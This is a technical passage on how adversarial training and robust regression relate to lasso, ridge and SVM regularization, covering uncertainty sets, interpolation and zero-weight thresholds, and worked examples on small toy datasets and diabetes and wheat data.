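In the lasso's uncertainty set, the adversary can use the full budget on every feature simultaneously. Suppose instead that the column lengths $t_j = \|u_j\|_2$ have to satisfy a joint limit $\|t\|_s \le c$, where $\|\cdot\|_s$ is any norm that ignores the signs and the order of the entries. For fixed lengths, the theorem gives a worst case of $\|r\|_2 + \sum_j t_j|w_j|$. Choosing the worst lengths is then the problem that defines the dual norm, so the total is

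$$\|r\|_2 + c\,\|w\|_{s*} ,$$

with $\|\cdot\|_{s*}$ the dual of $\|\cdot\|_s$. Xu and colleagues prove this as a corollary of a more general theorem, which allows any convex limits on the column lengths. The L2 norm of the residuals is not essential either. Any other norm works, provided that the same norm also measures the columns of $\Delta$.

If $s$ is the L2 norm, the limit applies to the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. El Ghaoui and Lebret studied this case in 1997. The penalty is $c\|w\|_2$, and the penalized problem matches ridge regression after re-tuning, by the same argument as for the lasso. When $R$ and $w$ are both nonzero, the solution also minimizes $\|r\|_2^2 + (Rc/\|w\|_2)\,\|w\|_2^2$. As in the Gaussian case, the match ends once the budget is large enough to make all weights zero.

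Xu and colleagues also mention sets in which the noise corrupts at most $k$ features that are not fixed in advance. The adversary then picks the $k$ features with the largest weights. The table lists the penalties for a column budget $c$, with their values for the weights (3, −1, 0.5).

| Limit on the columns of the perturbation | Penalty added to $\Vert r\Vert_2$ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Each length at most $c$ | $c\Vert w\Vert_1$ | $4.5c$ |
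| At most two columns change, each by at most $c$ | $c$ × sum of the two largest $\lvert w_j\rvert$ | $4c$ |
| Root of the sum of squared lengths at most $c$ | $c\Vert w\Vert_2$ | about $3.20c$ |
| Sum of the lengths at most $c$ | $c\Vert w\Vert_\infty$ | $3c$ |

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, put such results into one theorem. Let $h$ be any norm on the weights, and let the uncertainty set contain every $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta v\|_2 \le c\,h(v)$ for all vectors $v$. The worst case is then $\|r\|_2 + c\,h(w)$. The triangle inequality again gives the upper bound, and the perturbation that attains it is a multiple of the residual vector $r$ times a row vector $u^\top$, where $u$ is the direction that most increases the score for its size. This perturbation moves every sample along the same line in feature space,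 by an amount proportional to the sample's residual.

This matrix has rank one, so it has a single nonzero singular value. Limiting its largest singular value, the sum of its singular values or the square root of their summed squares therefore puts the same limit on it. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that for least squares all of these uncertainty sets lead to the penalty $c\|w\|_2$, so one cannot infer the noise model from an L2 penalty.

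They also observe that the lasso's perturbation set, the matrices $\Delta$ whose columns have L2 length at most $c$, can be defined without the L1 norm. It is exactly the set of matrices for which $\|\Delta v\|_2$ is at most $c$ times the number of nonzero entries of $v$, for all $v$ of L2 norm at most 1. Setting $v$ to 1 for one feature and 0 for the rest shows that each column of such a matrix has length at most $c$. Conversely, if every column has length at most $c$, then $\|\Delta v\|_2 \le c\|v\|_1$, and $\|v\|_1$ is at most the number of nonzero entries because no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value.

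Combining two kinds of perturbation can also add their penalties. An adversary who applies one perturbation with limited column lengths and another with a limited Frobenius norm can align both with the residuals, which yields $\|r\|_2 + \lambda\|w\|_1 + \mu\|w\|_2$. This is a form of the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge regression. Bertsimas and Copenhaver's formula for it mistakenly applies the limit $\lambda$ to each entry of the first matrix instead of to each column's length. As their later analysis of entrywise limits shows, the entrywise set is larger, and its worst case is not an L1 penalty added to $\|r\|_2$.

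Letting the adversary alter the targets as well does not change any of these fits. If the target vector can move by a length of up to $\rho$, the worst case grows by $\rho$, which does not depend on the weights.

### A budget for each sample

Adversarial training limits the norm of every row of $\Delta$ to $\varepsilon$. The closed form for the squared loss then gives

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \|r - \Delta w\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(|r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2} .$$

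The right-hand side is the square root of $n$ times the adversarial training loss. Multiplying by $n$ and taking the square root do not change which weights minimize the loss, so robust regression with row limits and adversarial training give the same weights, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out.

Write $a = \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The expression under the root is the squared length of the vector with entries $|r_i| + a$, which is the sum of the vector of absolute residuals and a vector whose $n$ entries all equal $a$. Their lengths are $\|r\|_2$ and $\sqrt{n}\,a$, so the triangle inequality gives

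$$\sqrt{\sum_i \big(|r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2} \;\le\; \|r\|_2 + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

When $a$ is positive and the residuals are nonzero, equality requires the two vectors to point in the same direction, which means all $|r_i|$ are equal. For an L-infinity budget, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{n}$ times the square-root lasso objective with $\lambda = \varepsilon$.

With $n = 2$ samples and $a = \varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 1$, residuals $r = (3, 4)$ give a bound of $\|r\|_2 + \sqrt{n}\,a = 5 + \sqrt{2} \approx 6.414$. The row-limited worst case is only slightly less, at $\sqrt{4^2 + 5^2} \approx 6.403$. Residuals $(0, 5)$ give the same bound, but their worst case is $\sqrt{1^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.083$. The difference between the squared bound and the squared worst case is $2a(\sqrt{n}\,\|r\|_2 - \|r\|_1)$, which measures how unevenly the error is spread across samples.

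The inequality holds because every row-limited perturbation is also available to an adversary with column budget $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. Under an L-infinity budget, no entry of $\Delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so no column has Euclidean norm above $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. The column adversary can also move some samples by more than $\varepsilon$. With two samples and residuals (0, 5), it leaves the first sample alone and moves every feature of the second by $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. With residuals (3, 4), it moves the features by about $0.85\varepsilon$ and $1.13\varepsilon$, respectively. Its best perturbation stays within $\varepsilon$ for every sample only when the residuals are equal in magnitude.

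### Where only bounds hold

Bertsimas and Copenhaver determine when the worst-case loss is exactly the unperturbed loss plus a penalty that depends on the weights alone. When each sample's perturbation is limited separately, this holds if the loss is the sum of the absolute residuals, as in the previous section, or the largest absolute residual, which the adversary can always increase by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. It holds for no other Lp norm of the residuals, so it does not hold for least squares.

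One of their examples is L-infinity adversarial training under another name. They limit every entry of the perturbation matrix to $\varepsilon$ and measure the residuals in the L2 norm, for which they obtain

$$\|r\|_2 + \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \;\le\; \text{worst case} \;\le\; \|r\|_2 + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

The lower bound also follows from comparing sets, since a column of length at most $\varepsilon$ has no entry above $\varepsilon$. Neither constant can be improved. The upper bound is exact when all absolute residuals are equal. For any fixed nonzero weights, this restricts the residual vector to finitely many lines through the origin, so it almost never holds. The lower bound approaches equality as one residual grows while the others stay at zero. For example, residuals (0, 50) with $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 1$ give 51.01, against a lower bound of 51.

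The two penalties differ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 21 for the 442 diabetes patients. Bertsimas and Copenhaver warn that this gap between the bounds can be quite large when there are many data points, but for typical residuals the worst case is close to the upper bound. For a small budget, the worst case exceeds $\|r\|_2$ by about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ times the ratio of the mean absolute residual to the root mean square residual. This ratio is about 0.80 for Gaussian residuals at any sample size, and it falls to $1/\sqrt{n}$ only if just one sample has a nonzero residual. As the budget grows, the excess approaches $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ itself, so the multiple rises towards 1.

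A near match between objectives is still no guarantee that the solutions match. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that when the equivalence fails, a solution of the robust problem need not solve the penalized problem for any positive penalty strength, and vice versa. A tiny dataset is enough to see this. Take three samples with one feature, equal to 1 each time, and targets 10, 11 and 11. Least squares returns the average, $w \approx 10.67$, and any lasso or ridge penalty pulls the weight below that. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ returns

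$$w = \frac{32 - 12\varepsilon}{3 - 2\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2} \approx 10.88 ,$$

which is larger than the least-squares weight. The cause is the mean absolute residual in the expanded loss. Raising $w$ brings the prediction closer to two of the three targets, so the mean absolute residual falls, and here this is worth more than the extra norm. No positive $\lambda$ in the lasso or ridge regression can reproduce that fit. Some datasets do make the solutions coincide, under conditions that belong with the study of how the fit changes with $\varepsilon$.

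### One budget shared by all samples

A change to the sample budget restores the exact equivalence for least squares. Let the adversary choose how much to perturb each sample, subject to a limit on the average squared size:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

The root mean square residual obeys the triangle inequality too. It can therefore rise by at most the root mean square of the shifts $w \cdot \delta_i$, which is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The adversary reaches this limit by giving each sample a perturbation whose size is proportional to its absolute residual. The result is

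$$\max \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i - w\cdot\delta_i)^2} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2} \;+\; \varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

If the size of each $\delta_i$ is measured in the L-infinity norm, this is exactly the square-root lasso with $\lambda = \varepsilon$. With the L2 norm, the solutions match those of ridge regression after re-tuning the regularization strength.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy studied this adversary as Wasserstein distributionally robust regression. The adversary may replace the training data with any distribution within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$. Here, this distance is the smallest root-mean-square length by which the inputs' probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, with the targets held fixed. The adversary may also split a sample and move the parts to different places, but this doesn't increase the loss it can cause, because the triangle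 inequality covers split samples as well.

The squared form of this worst case differs from the adversarial training loss in a single term:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|w\|_* \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2} \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

The middle term uses the root mean square residual instead of the mean absolute residual used in adversarial training. The loss therefore depends on the data only through the mean squared error, as in the lasso and ridge regression. In the earlier three-sample example, this removes the benefit of moving towards the majority, and the fit can no longer exceed the least-squares weight.

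For L-infinity budgets, the three uncertainty sets are nested. Any perturbation that changes each sample by at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies the shared budget, and any perturbation within the shared budget has columns no longer than $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. The column budget is the loosest because it lets the adversary concentrate on one sample for the first feature and on a different sample for the second. However, the adversary's best perturbation has the same magnitude for every feature in a sample, proportional to that sample's residual, so it also satisfies the shared budget. The shared and column budgets therefore produce the same objective.

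Bounding the average of $\|\delta_i\|^p$ by $\varepsilon^p$ interpolates between the shared and the individual budget. At $p = 2$ this gives the square-root lasso. As $p$ grows, the bound restricts large perturbations of single samples more tightly, and in the limit no sample may move by more than $\varepsilon$, which is adversarial training. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro placed the same two methods at the ends of one family in 2026.

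### Support vector machines

A shared budget also gives an exact result for classification with the hinge loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, limit the total size of the perturbations to $C$, so that $\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le C$. They assume that the training data are not separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training label right. With $m_i$ for the unperturbed margin of sample $i$, the worst total hinge loss is then

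$$\sum_i \max(0, 1 - m_i) + C\|w\|_* .$$

For an L2 budget this is the support vector machine, apart from its usual squared norm, which again only requires re-tuning.

The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. A perturbation of size $\|\delta_i\|$ therefore adds at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$ to the loss of its sample, and perturbations with total size $C$ add at most $C\|w\|_*$. Because the data are not separable, some sample has a margin of zero or less. Its hinge loss rises as fast as its margin falls, so the worst perturbation of size $C$ to that sample adds exactly $C\|w\|_*$. An adversary who may perturb only one sample can increase the total loss as much as one who may spread the same total perturbation over all of them. Xu and colleagues use this to extend the theorem to every uncertainty set that lies between the sets available to these two adversaries.

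Xu and colleagues present the shared budget as a less pessimistic alternative to per-sample limits. The smallest per-sample set that contains the shared one lets every sample move by $C$, for a total of $nC$, and its penalty coefficient can be as large as $nC$. This comparison depends on the sizes of the sets. If each sample gets $C/n$ instead, the per-sample set sits inside the shared one, and its adversary is weaker because the budget assigned to samples safely beyond the margin does not increase the loss. The appropriate set depends on the threat. An attacker who can tamper with each future input separately has a per-sample budget, whereas random errors rarely hit every sample in its worst direction. They use this property of random errors to explain why ordinary support vector machines often do better than classifiers built for per-sample attacks when the noise is neutral.

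Because the penalty is proportional to $C$, averaging the worst-case loss over a probability distribution for $C$ replaces $C$ with its mean in the formula. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest using the expected total perturbation as the penalty strength instead of tuning it by cross-validation. If the noise is unknown, they suggest splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a perturbed copy of the other to estimate the direction and size of the variation. This estimate can also justify a different norm. For example, rescaling the features to equal variance before training amounts to assuming that the noise in each feature is proportional to that feature's spread.

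They use the same idea to prove that regularized support vector machines generalize to new data. They pair each test sample with a training sample that has the same label and lies within a distance $c$. Each paired test sample is then a perturbed training sample, and the norm penalty bounds its loss. As $n$ grows, the share of unpaired test samples tends to zero. The proof divides the input space into small cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of features. The result therefore describes the limit and gives little guidance for a high-dimensional dataset of ordinary size.

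For separable data, the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. A simple example has one feature, no constant term, a positive sample at $x = 1$, a negative one at $x = -1$, and a total perturbation budget of 0.5. At $w = 2$ both margins are 2, and the adversary can lower one of them to 1, so the worst-case hinge loss is zero. The penalized loss at the same weight is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Any weight of 2 or more minimizes the worst-case loss, whereas the penalized loss reaches its minimum of 0.5 at $w = 1$. The same gap can arise in support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, a common choice, because distinct training inputs are always separable in the transformed space. Xu and colleagues can therefore give only the upper bound for them.

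## How the solution changes as the perturbation budget grows

In adversarially trained regression, the weights can stay fixed over a range of perturbation budgets as $\varepsilon$ grows, and they reach zero at a finite $\varepsilon$. Two samples are enough to show both effects.

### Two samples and one feature

Let the single feature equal 1 in both samples, with targets 2 and 1 and no constant term. Least squares gives $w = 1.5$. For any weight between 1 and 2, the first prediction is too low and the second too high, so the total adversarial loss is

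$$(2 - w + \varepsilon w)^2 + (w - 1 + \varepsilon w)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{3 - \varepsilon}{2 + 2\varepsilon^2} .$$

The weight falls from 1.5 to 1.436 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and reaches 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. It then stays at 1 until $\varepsilon = 1$, where it drops to 0. The last two columns of the table give the penalty strengths at which the lasso and ridge regression return the same weight.

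| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Weight | Lasso $\lambda$ | Ridge $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.436 | 0.129 | 0.045 |
| 0.25 | 1.294 | 0.412 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.5 or more |
| above 1 | 0 | 3 or more | none |

The ridge weight, $1.5/(1+\lambda)$, keeps decreasing as $\lambda$ grows, without staying at 1 over any range of $\lambda$, and never reaches zero. The lasso weight, $(3-\lambda)/2$, decreases linearly and reaches zero at $\lambda = 3$.

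The absolute residual in the adversarial loss causes the flat stretch. At $w = 1$ the model fits the second sample exactly. The expanded loss of that sample contains the term $2\varepsilon |w|\,|1 - w|$, which has a corner at $w = 1$, with slope $-2\varepsilon$ on the left and $2\varepsilon$ on the right. The other terms are smooth there and have a combined slope of $4\varepsilon^2 - 2$. The weight stays at the corner as long as this combined slope lies between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, which is true for $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 1. The lasso holds weights at zero because its penalty has a similar corner there. Adversarial training has additional corners wherever a residual is zero.

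The drop at $\varepsilon = 1$ occurs because the adversary can now erase the feature by moving it from 1 to 0. Every weight from 0 to 1 then gives the same total loss of 5. With a larger budget, the adversary can reverse the feature's sign, so only a weight of zero minimizes the worst-case loss.

### Exact fits below a threshold

When there are more features than samples, and no input is a linear combination of the others, some weight vectors make all residuals zero. Their adversarial loss is $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, so the best of them is the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat w$, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm.

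In Theorem 1 of their 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that $\hat w$ also beats every inexact fit as long as the budget is small enough. Let $\hat\alpha$ be the vector of $n$ numbers that solves

$$\max_{\alpha} \; \alpha \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^\top \alpha\| \le 1 ,$$

with the constraint in the norm that limits the perturbations. Then $\hat w$ minimizes the adversarial training loss if and only if

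$$0 < \varepsilon \le \bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty} .$$

If several vectors solve the maximization, the relevant one has the smallest L-infinity norm. At $\varepsilon = 0$ every exact fit is optimal, but even a tiny positive budget singles out $\hat w$.

Their proof uses subgradients, which extend derivatives to functions with corners. For budgets up to the threshold, a shorter argument also works. By convex duality, $\hat\alpha \cdot y = \|\hat w\|_*$. Now take any other weights $w$, with residuals $r$. Since $\|X^\top\hat\alpha\| \le 1$, their norm satisfies

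$$\|w\|_* \ge \hat\alpha \cdot Xw = \hat\alpha \cdot (y - r) \ge \|\hat w\|_* - \sum_i |\hat\alpha_i|\,|r_i| .$$

The mean of squares is at least the square of the mean, so the adversarial loss of $w$ is at least

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2 \;\ge\; \Big(\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_* + \sum_i \big(\tfrac{1}{n} - \varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i|\big)|r_i|\Big)^2 .$$

When $\varepsilon \le \bar\varepsilon$, every term in the last sum is nonnegative, so the loss is at least $\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_*^2$, the loss of the exact fit.

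The number $|\hat\alpha_i|$ measures how much norm it takes to fit sample $i$ exactly. Leaving a residual of size $t$ on that sample increases the mean absolute residual by $t/n$ and reduces the norm term by up to $\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i|t$. Above the threshold, the reduction exceeds the increase for at least one sample, and the model stops fitting it exactly. Ridge regression and the lasso have no such threshold. A tiny residual adds almost nothing to their squared loss, so with any positive penalty, a small misfit lowers the total objective. Ridge regression reaches the minimum-L2-norm interpolator only in the limit $\lambda \to 0$. The lasso can have several solutions when there are more features than samples, but the one that LARS returns tends to a minimum-L1-norm interpolator in the same limit.

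Suppose each of two samples has its own feature, so the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the targets are again 2 and 1. Under an L-infinity budget, $\hat\alpha = (1, 1)$ and the threshold is 0.5. The weights are (2, 1), an exact fit, up to that budget and close to (1, 0) just above it. The lasso moves gradually between the same two points, returning $(2-\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ until $\lambda = 1$. Adversarial training skips the fits in between, because they all tie at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and none is optimal at any other budget.

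The threshold can be very small when two inputs are nearly identical but have different targets. Take inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1.01) with targets 0 and 1. An exact fit must have a weight of 100 on the third feature and weights that sum to −100 on the other two, so the L1 norm of the weight vector is at least 200. In this example, $\hat\alpha = (-201, 200)$ and the L-infinity threshold is $1/402$, or about 0.0025.

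This dataset also contradicts an earlier claim by Ribeiro and colleagues, made in 2022, that training interpolates for every budget below the smallest nonzero entry of $X$ in absolute value, which here is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the exact fit has an adversarial loss of at least $100^2 = 10{,}000$, while setting all weights to zero gives 0.5. The 2023 theorem replaces that claim. The 2023 paper also gives a lower bound on $\bar\varepsilon$ that doesn't require solving for $\hat\alpha$. For L-infinity budgets, $n\bar\varepsilon$ is at least the smallest singular value of $X$ divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Near-duplicate inputs make this singular value small.

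### Simulations with 60 samples and 200 features

To see the transition, Ribeiro and colleagues generated 60 samples with 200 independent standard Gaussian features. The targets were a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. They repeated this five times and plotted the training error against the inverse of the budget or the penalty. The error declined steadily as the penalty weakened in ridge regression and the lasso, but in adversarial training it dropped abruptly to zero, up to numerical precision, at the budget the theorem predicts. They found the same drop in other synthetic data, in randomly generated nonlinear features of the diabetes data, and in the wheat genome data. The 2022 version of the wheat experiment trained on 252 wheat lines with 16,000 genetic features.

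Their explanation for the drop uses a single sample, with an input of L2 length 1 and a target of 1. The best weights lie along the input, $w = ax$, so the loss is the square of $|1 - a| + \varepsilon|a|$. Between $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ this expression is linear with slope $\varepsilon - 1$. The minimum is therefore at $a = 1$ for $\varepsilon < 1$ and at $a = 0$ for $\varepsilon > 1$, so the solution jumps from an exact fit to zero weights. With more samples the change is usually less abrupt. The squared loss discourages large residuals on a few samples, so the residuals tend to shrink continuously as the budget falls. They still reach zero at a positive budget, which looks like a sudden drop on a logarithmic scale.

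The regression solver from the 2024 paper divides by residuals and weights when it recomputes its ridge penalties, so exact zeros cause problems. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore add $10^{-20}$ inside the square roots that replace the absolute values.

The threshold also limits how fragile an interpolating model can be. Consider the root mean square error on new data, with and without an adversary of budget $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ in the same norm as in training. The 2023 paper shows that the two differ by at most

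$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{test}}}{\bar\varepsilon} \times \big(\text{root of the training loss at budget } \bar\varepsilon\big) .$$

For an interpolator that root is $\bar\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*$, so $\bar\varepsilon$ cancels and the bound is $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\|\hat w\|_*$. A high threshold still helps, because the paper also shows that $\bar\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*$ is at most the mean absolute target. Doubling the threshold therefore halves the largest norm $\hat w$ can have for given targets.

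With 60 samples, the threshold rose with the number of Gaussian features. In all the plotted settings, it also rose relative to the typical size of an input, and the attacked test error of the interpolators fell. These results are for attacks that use the same norm in training and at test time, and a different norm at test time can reverse them. The training budget with the lowest attacked test error did not always equal the budget of the test-time attack.

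A model that fits noisy data exactly may predict new data poorly. On the wheat data with 1,000 features, the tuned lasso and tuned L-infinity adversarial training predicted new lines much better than the minimum-L1-norm interpolator. With more features, the three methods performed similarly.

### Zero weights above a second threshold

At the other end of the path, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that zero weights are optimal if and only if

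$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1} ,$$

with the numerator in the perturbation norm. To see why, move the weights from zero by a small vector $v$. The total squared error changes by about $-2\,(X^\top y)\cdot v$, and the adversary adds about $2\varepsilon\|v\|_*\|y\|_1$. Among all $v$ with a given dual norm, the best one achieves $(X^\top y)\cdot v = \|X^\top y\|\,\|v\|_*$. The move pays off only if $\|X^\top y\|$ exceeds $\varepsilon\|y\|_1$.

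In the one-feature example, both quantities are 3, so the threshold is 1. In the example with a feature for each sample, the L-infinity threshold is 2/3. The weights stay at (2, 1) until the perturbation budget reaches 0.5, where they drop to (1, 0). The first weight then shrinks to 0 as the budget grows to 2/3.

The lasso weights also all reach zero at a finite penalty, $\lambda = 2\|X^\top y\|_\infty/n$, but the adversarial threshold is more useful for choosing a budget because it doesn't depend on the scale of the targets. Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) replace the targets with random Gaussian numbers $\xi$, compute $\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty/\|\xi\|_1$ many times, and take the 95th percentile as the default budget for L-infinity training. If the real targets were pure Gaussian noise of any strength, this budget would set every weight to zero about 95% of the time. On the wheat data, the default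 gave an $R^2$ of 0.35, against 0.38 for the lasso with a cross-validated penalty, and the interquartile ranges over bootstrap samples overlapped heavily.

A theorem from 2023 motivates this choice. Suppose the targets are $Xw_0 + e$, where $w_0$ contains the true weights and $e$ the noise. If the L-infinity budget is more than three times $\|X^\top e\|_\infty/\|e\|_1$, the mean squared difference between the fitted and true scores on the training inputs is at most

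$$8\varepsilon\|w_0\|_1\Big(\frac{1}{n}\|e\|_1 + 10\,\varepsilon\|w_0\|_1\Big) .$$

For Gaussian noise and bounded features, a budget proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ is large enough with high probability, whatever the noise level. The factor of three was too conservative in practice, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.5 on the wheat data.

If $\|w_0\|_1$ stays bounded, then with enough samples the budgets that the theorem covers lie above the interpolation threshold. Below the threshold, the solution is the interpolator, which reproduces the noise exactly. Its mean squared error relative to the true scores is therefore the noise variance, which does not shrink as $n$ grows. The theorem's bound does shrink, so it cannot hold for the interpolator once $n$ is large enough.

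### When the solution is also a lasso or ridge solution

Between the two thresholds, the match with the lasso and ridge regression depends on the signs of the residuals. Let $s_i$ be the sign of the residual of sample $i$ at the adversarial solution, and suppose that no residual is zero. For nearby weights the signs stay the same, so the mean absolute residual is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i y_i - \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i s_i x_i\Big)\cdot w .$$

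If $\sum_i s_i x_i = 0$, the second part vanishes and the mean absolute residual is locally a constant, $c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i y_i$. Up to another constant, the adversarial loss near the solution is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \big(\varepsilon\|w\|_* + c\big)^2 .$$

This function is convex, so the adversarial solution also minimizes it over all weights. Its penalty depends only on the norm and increases with it. As in the Gaussian case, the adversarial solution is therefore also a lasso solution under an L-infinity budget and, if the fit is nonzero, a ridge solution under an L2 budget.

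The one-feature example meets this condition for budgets below 0.5. The residuals have opposite signs and the inputs are equal, so $\sum_i s_i x_i = 1 - 1 = 0$. The earlier example with three equal inputs and targets 10, 11 and 11 does not meet it because two residuals are positive and one is negative, so the sum is 1 and the match fails.

Proposition 4 of the 2023 paper gives conditions that are easier to check. The features must be centred, so that each averages zero over the samples, and the targets must be non-negative. The weights must also be small enough that

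$$\|w\|_* \le \min_i \frac{|y_i|}{\|x_i\|} .$$

The dual-norm bound then implies that no prediction exceeds its target in absolute value, so no residual is negative. Taking every sign as $+1$ gives $\sum_i s_i x_i = \sum_i x_i = 0$, and $c$ is the average target $\bar y$. If the targets are strictly positive, these conditions hold near the zero-solution threshold, where the weights are small.

Comparing slopes gives the matching penalty for an L-infinity budget,

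$$\lambda = 2\varepsilon\big(c + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big) .$$

In the one-feature example, $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give $0.2 \times (0.5 + 0.1436) \approx 0.129$, the value in the table. But the right-hand side contains the norm of the solution and, outside Proposition 4, the signs of its residuals, so Ribeiro and colleagues find no closed-form map from $\varepsilon$ to $\lambda$. They stress in their conference slides that the $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ that produce the same fit are generally different numbers. The map also need not be one-to-one. In the table, every budget from 0.5 up to 1 corresponds to the single lasso penalty $\lambda = 1$, and the budget 1 corresponds to all penalties from 1 to 3.

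For targets of either sign, the 2023 paper gives an approximation. Suppose the inputs come from a symmetric distribution with mean zero, where $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. Flipping the signs of some inputs leaves the distribution unchanged, so the average of $s_i x_i$ should tend to zero as $n$ grows. Adversarial training should then nearly minimize the same penalized loss.

This argument assumes the signs are unrelated to the inputs, but a residual depends on its input unless the weights equal the true ones. A model that shrinks a positive weight too far tends to underpredict when that feature is large and overpredict when it is very negative. The average of $s_i x_i$ then converges to a nonzero value, which should be small when the shrinkage is mild compared with the noise. The approximation is therefore most credible for small budgets. It is unnecessary in the Gaussian model discussed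 earlier, where the match is exact in the limit of many samples.

### The diabetes paths

The diabetes data have 442 patients and ten features, far too few features for an exact fit, so the weights approach the least-squares weights as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted each weight against the L1 norm of the weight vector, for the lasso and for L-infinity training. This axis let them compare the two methods without knowing which $\lambda$ corresponds to which $\varepsilon$, because fits with the same norm line up. The two sets of curves were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set some weights exactly to zero.

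They also marked the part of the path where no prediction exceeds its target in absolute value. The match is exact there, since the targets are positive and the features are normalized. The curves remained extremely similar outside that part, probably because the model has no intercept. With centred features, the residuals then have the same positive mean as the targets, so most of them stay positive and $\sum_i s_i x_i$ stays close to zero. If the model had an intercept, the residuals would have mixed signs and the agreement would depend more on the symmetry of the inputs. The diabetes plots are therefore a favourable case for the comparison.

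For L2 budgets, the paths resemble those of ridge regression until the budget becomes large. In the 2022 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues computed both sets of paths on a grid of 200 logarithmically spaced values. The ridge weights decayed slowly towards zero as the penalty grew, while the adversarially trained weights all dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3.

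## Why L-infinity training produces sparse weights

On the diabetes data, L-infinity training set some weights exactly to zero, as the lasso does. The derivative of the training loss with respect to a single weight explains why. The absolute residual of sample $i$ after the attack is $a_i = |r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the loss is the average of $a_i^2$.

### When a weight can be zero

Suppose that $w_j = 0$ and that no residual is zero. Raising $w_j$ to a small positive number $t$ changes $|r_i|$ by $-t\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,x_{ij}$ and adds $\varepsilon t$ to the shift in every sample. The loss therefore changes by about

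$$\frac{2t}{n}\Big(\varepsilon \sum_i a_i - \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,x_{ij}\Big).$$

Lowering $w_j$ to $-t$ reverses the sign in front of the second sum but not the first, because the norm grows in both directions. Neither change reduces the loss if and only if

$$\Big|\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,x_{ij}\Big| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i a_i .$$

If $w_j$ is not zero, the sum on the left must equal $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\sum_i a_i$. The loss is convex, so weights that meet these conditions for every feature minimize it. Where a residual is zero, some number between −1 and 1 replaces its sign, and this number is the same for all features.

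The product $a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)$ is the residual of sample $i$ on the attacked input, so the left-hand side measures the feature's association with the attacked residuals. By moving the feature by up to $\varepsilon$ in every sample, an adversary can change this association by up to $\varepsilon\sum_i a_i$. The weight can therefore be zero exactly when the adversary can erase the association. When all weights are zero, $a_i = |y_i|$ and the condition reduces to the zero-solution threshold for L-infinity budgets. The lasso has a similar rule, $|\sum_i r_i x_{ij}| \le n\lambda/2$, but its threshold does not scale with the residuals.

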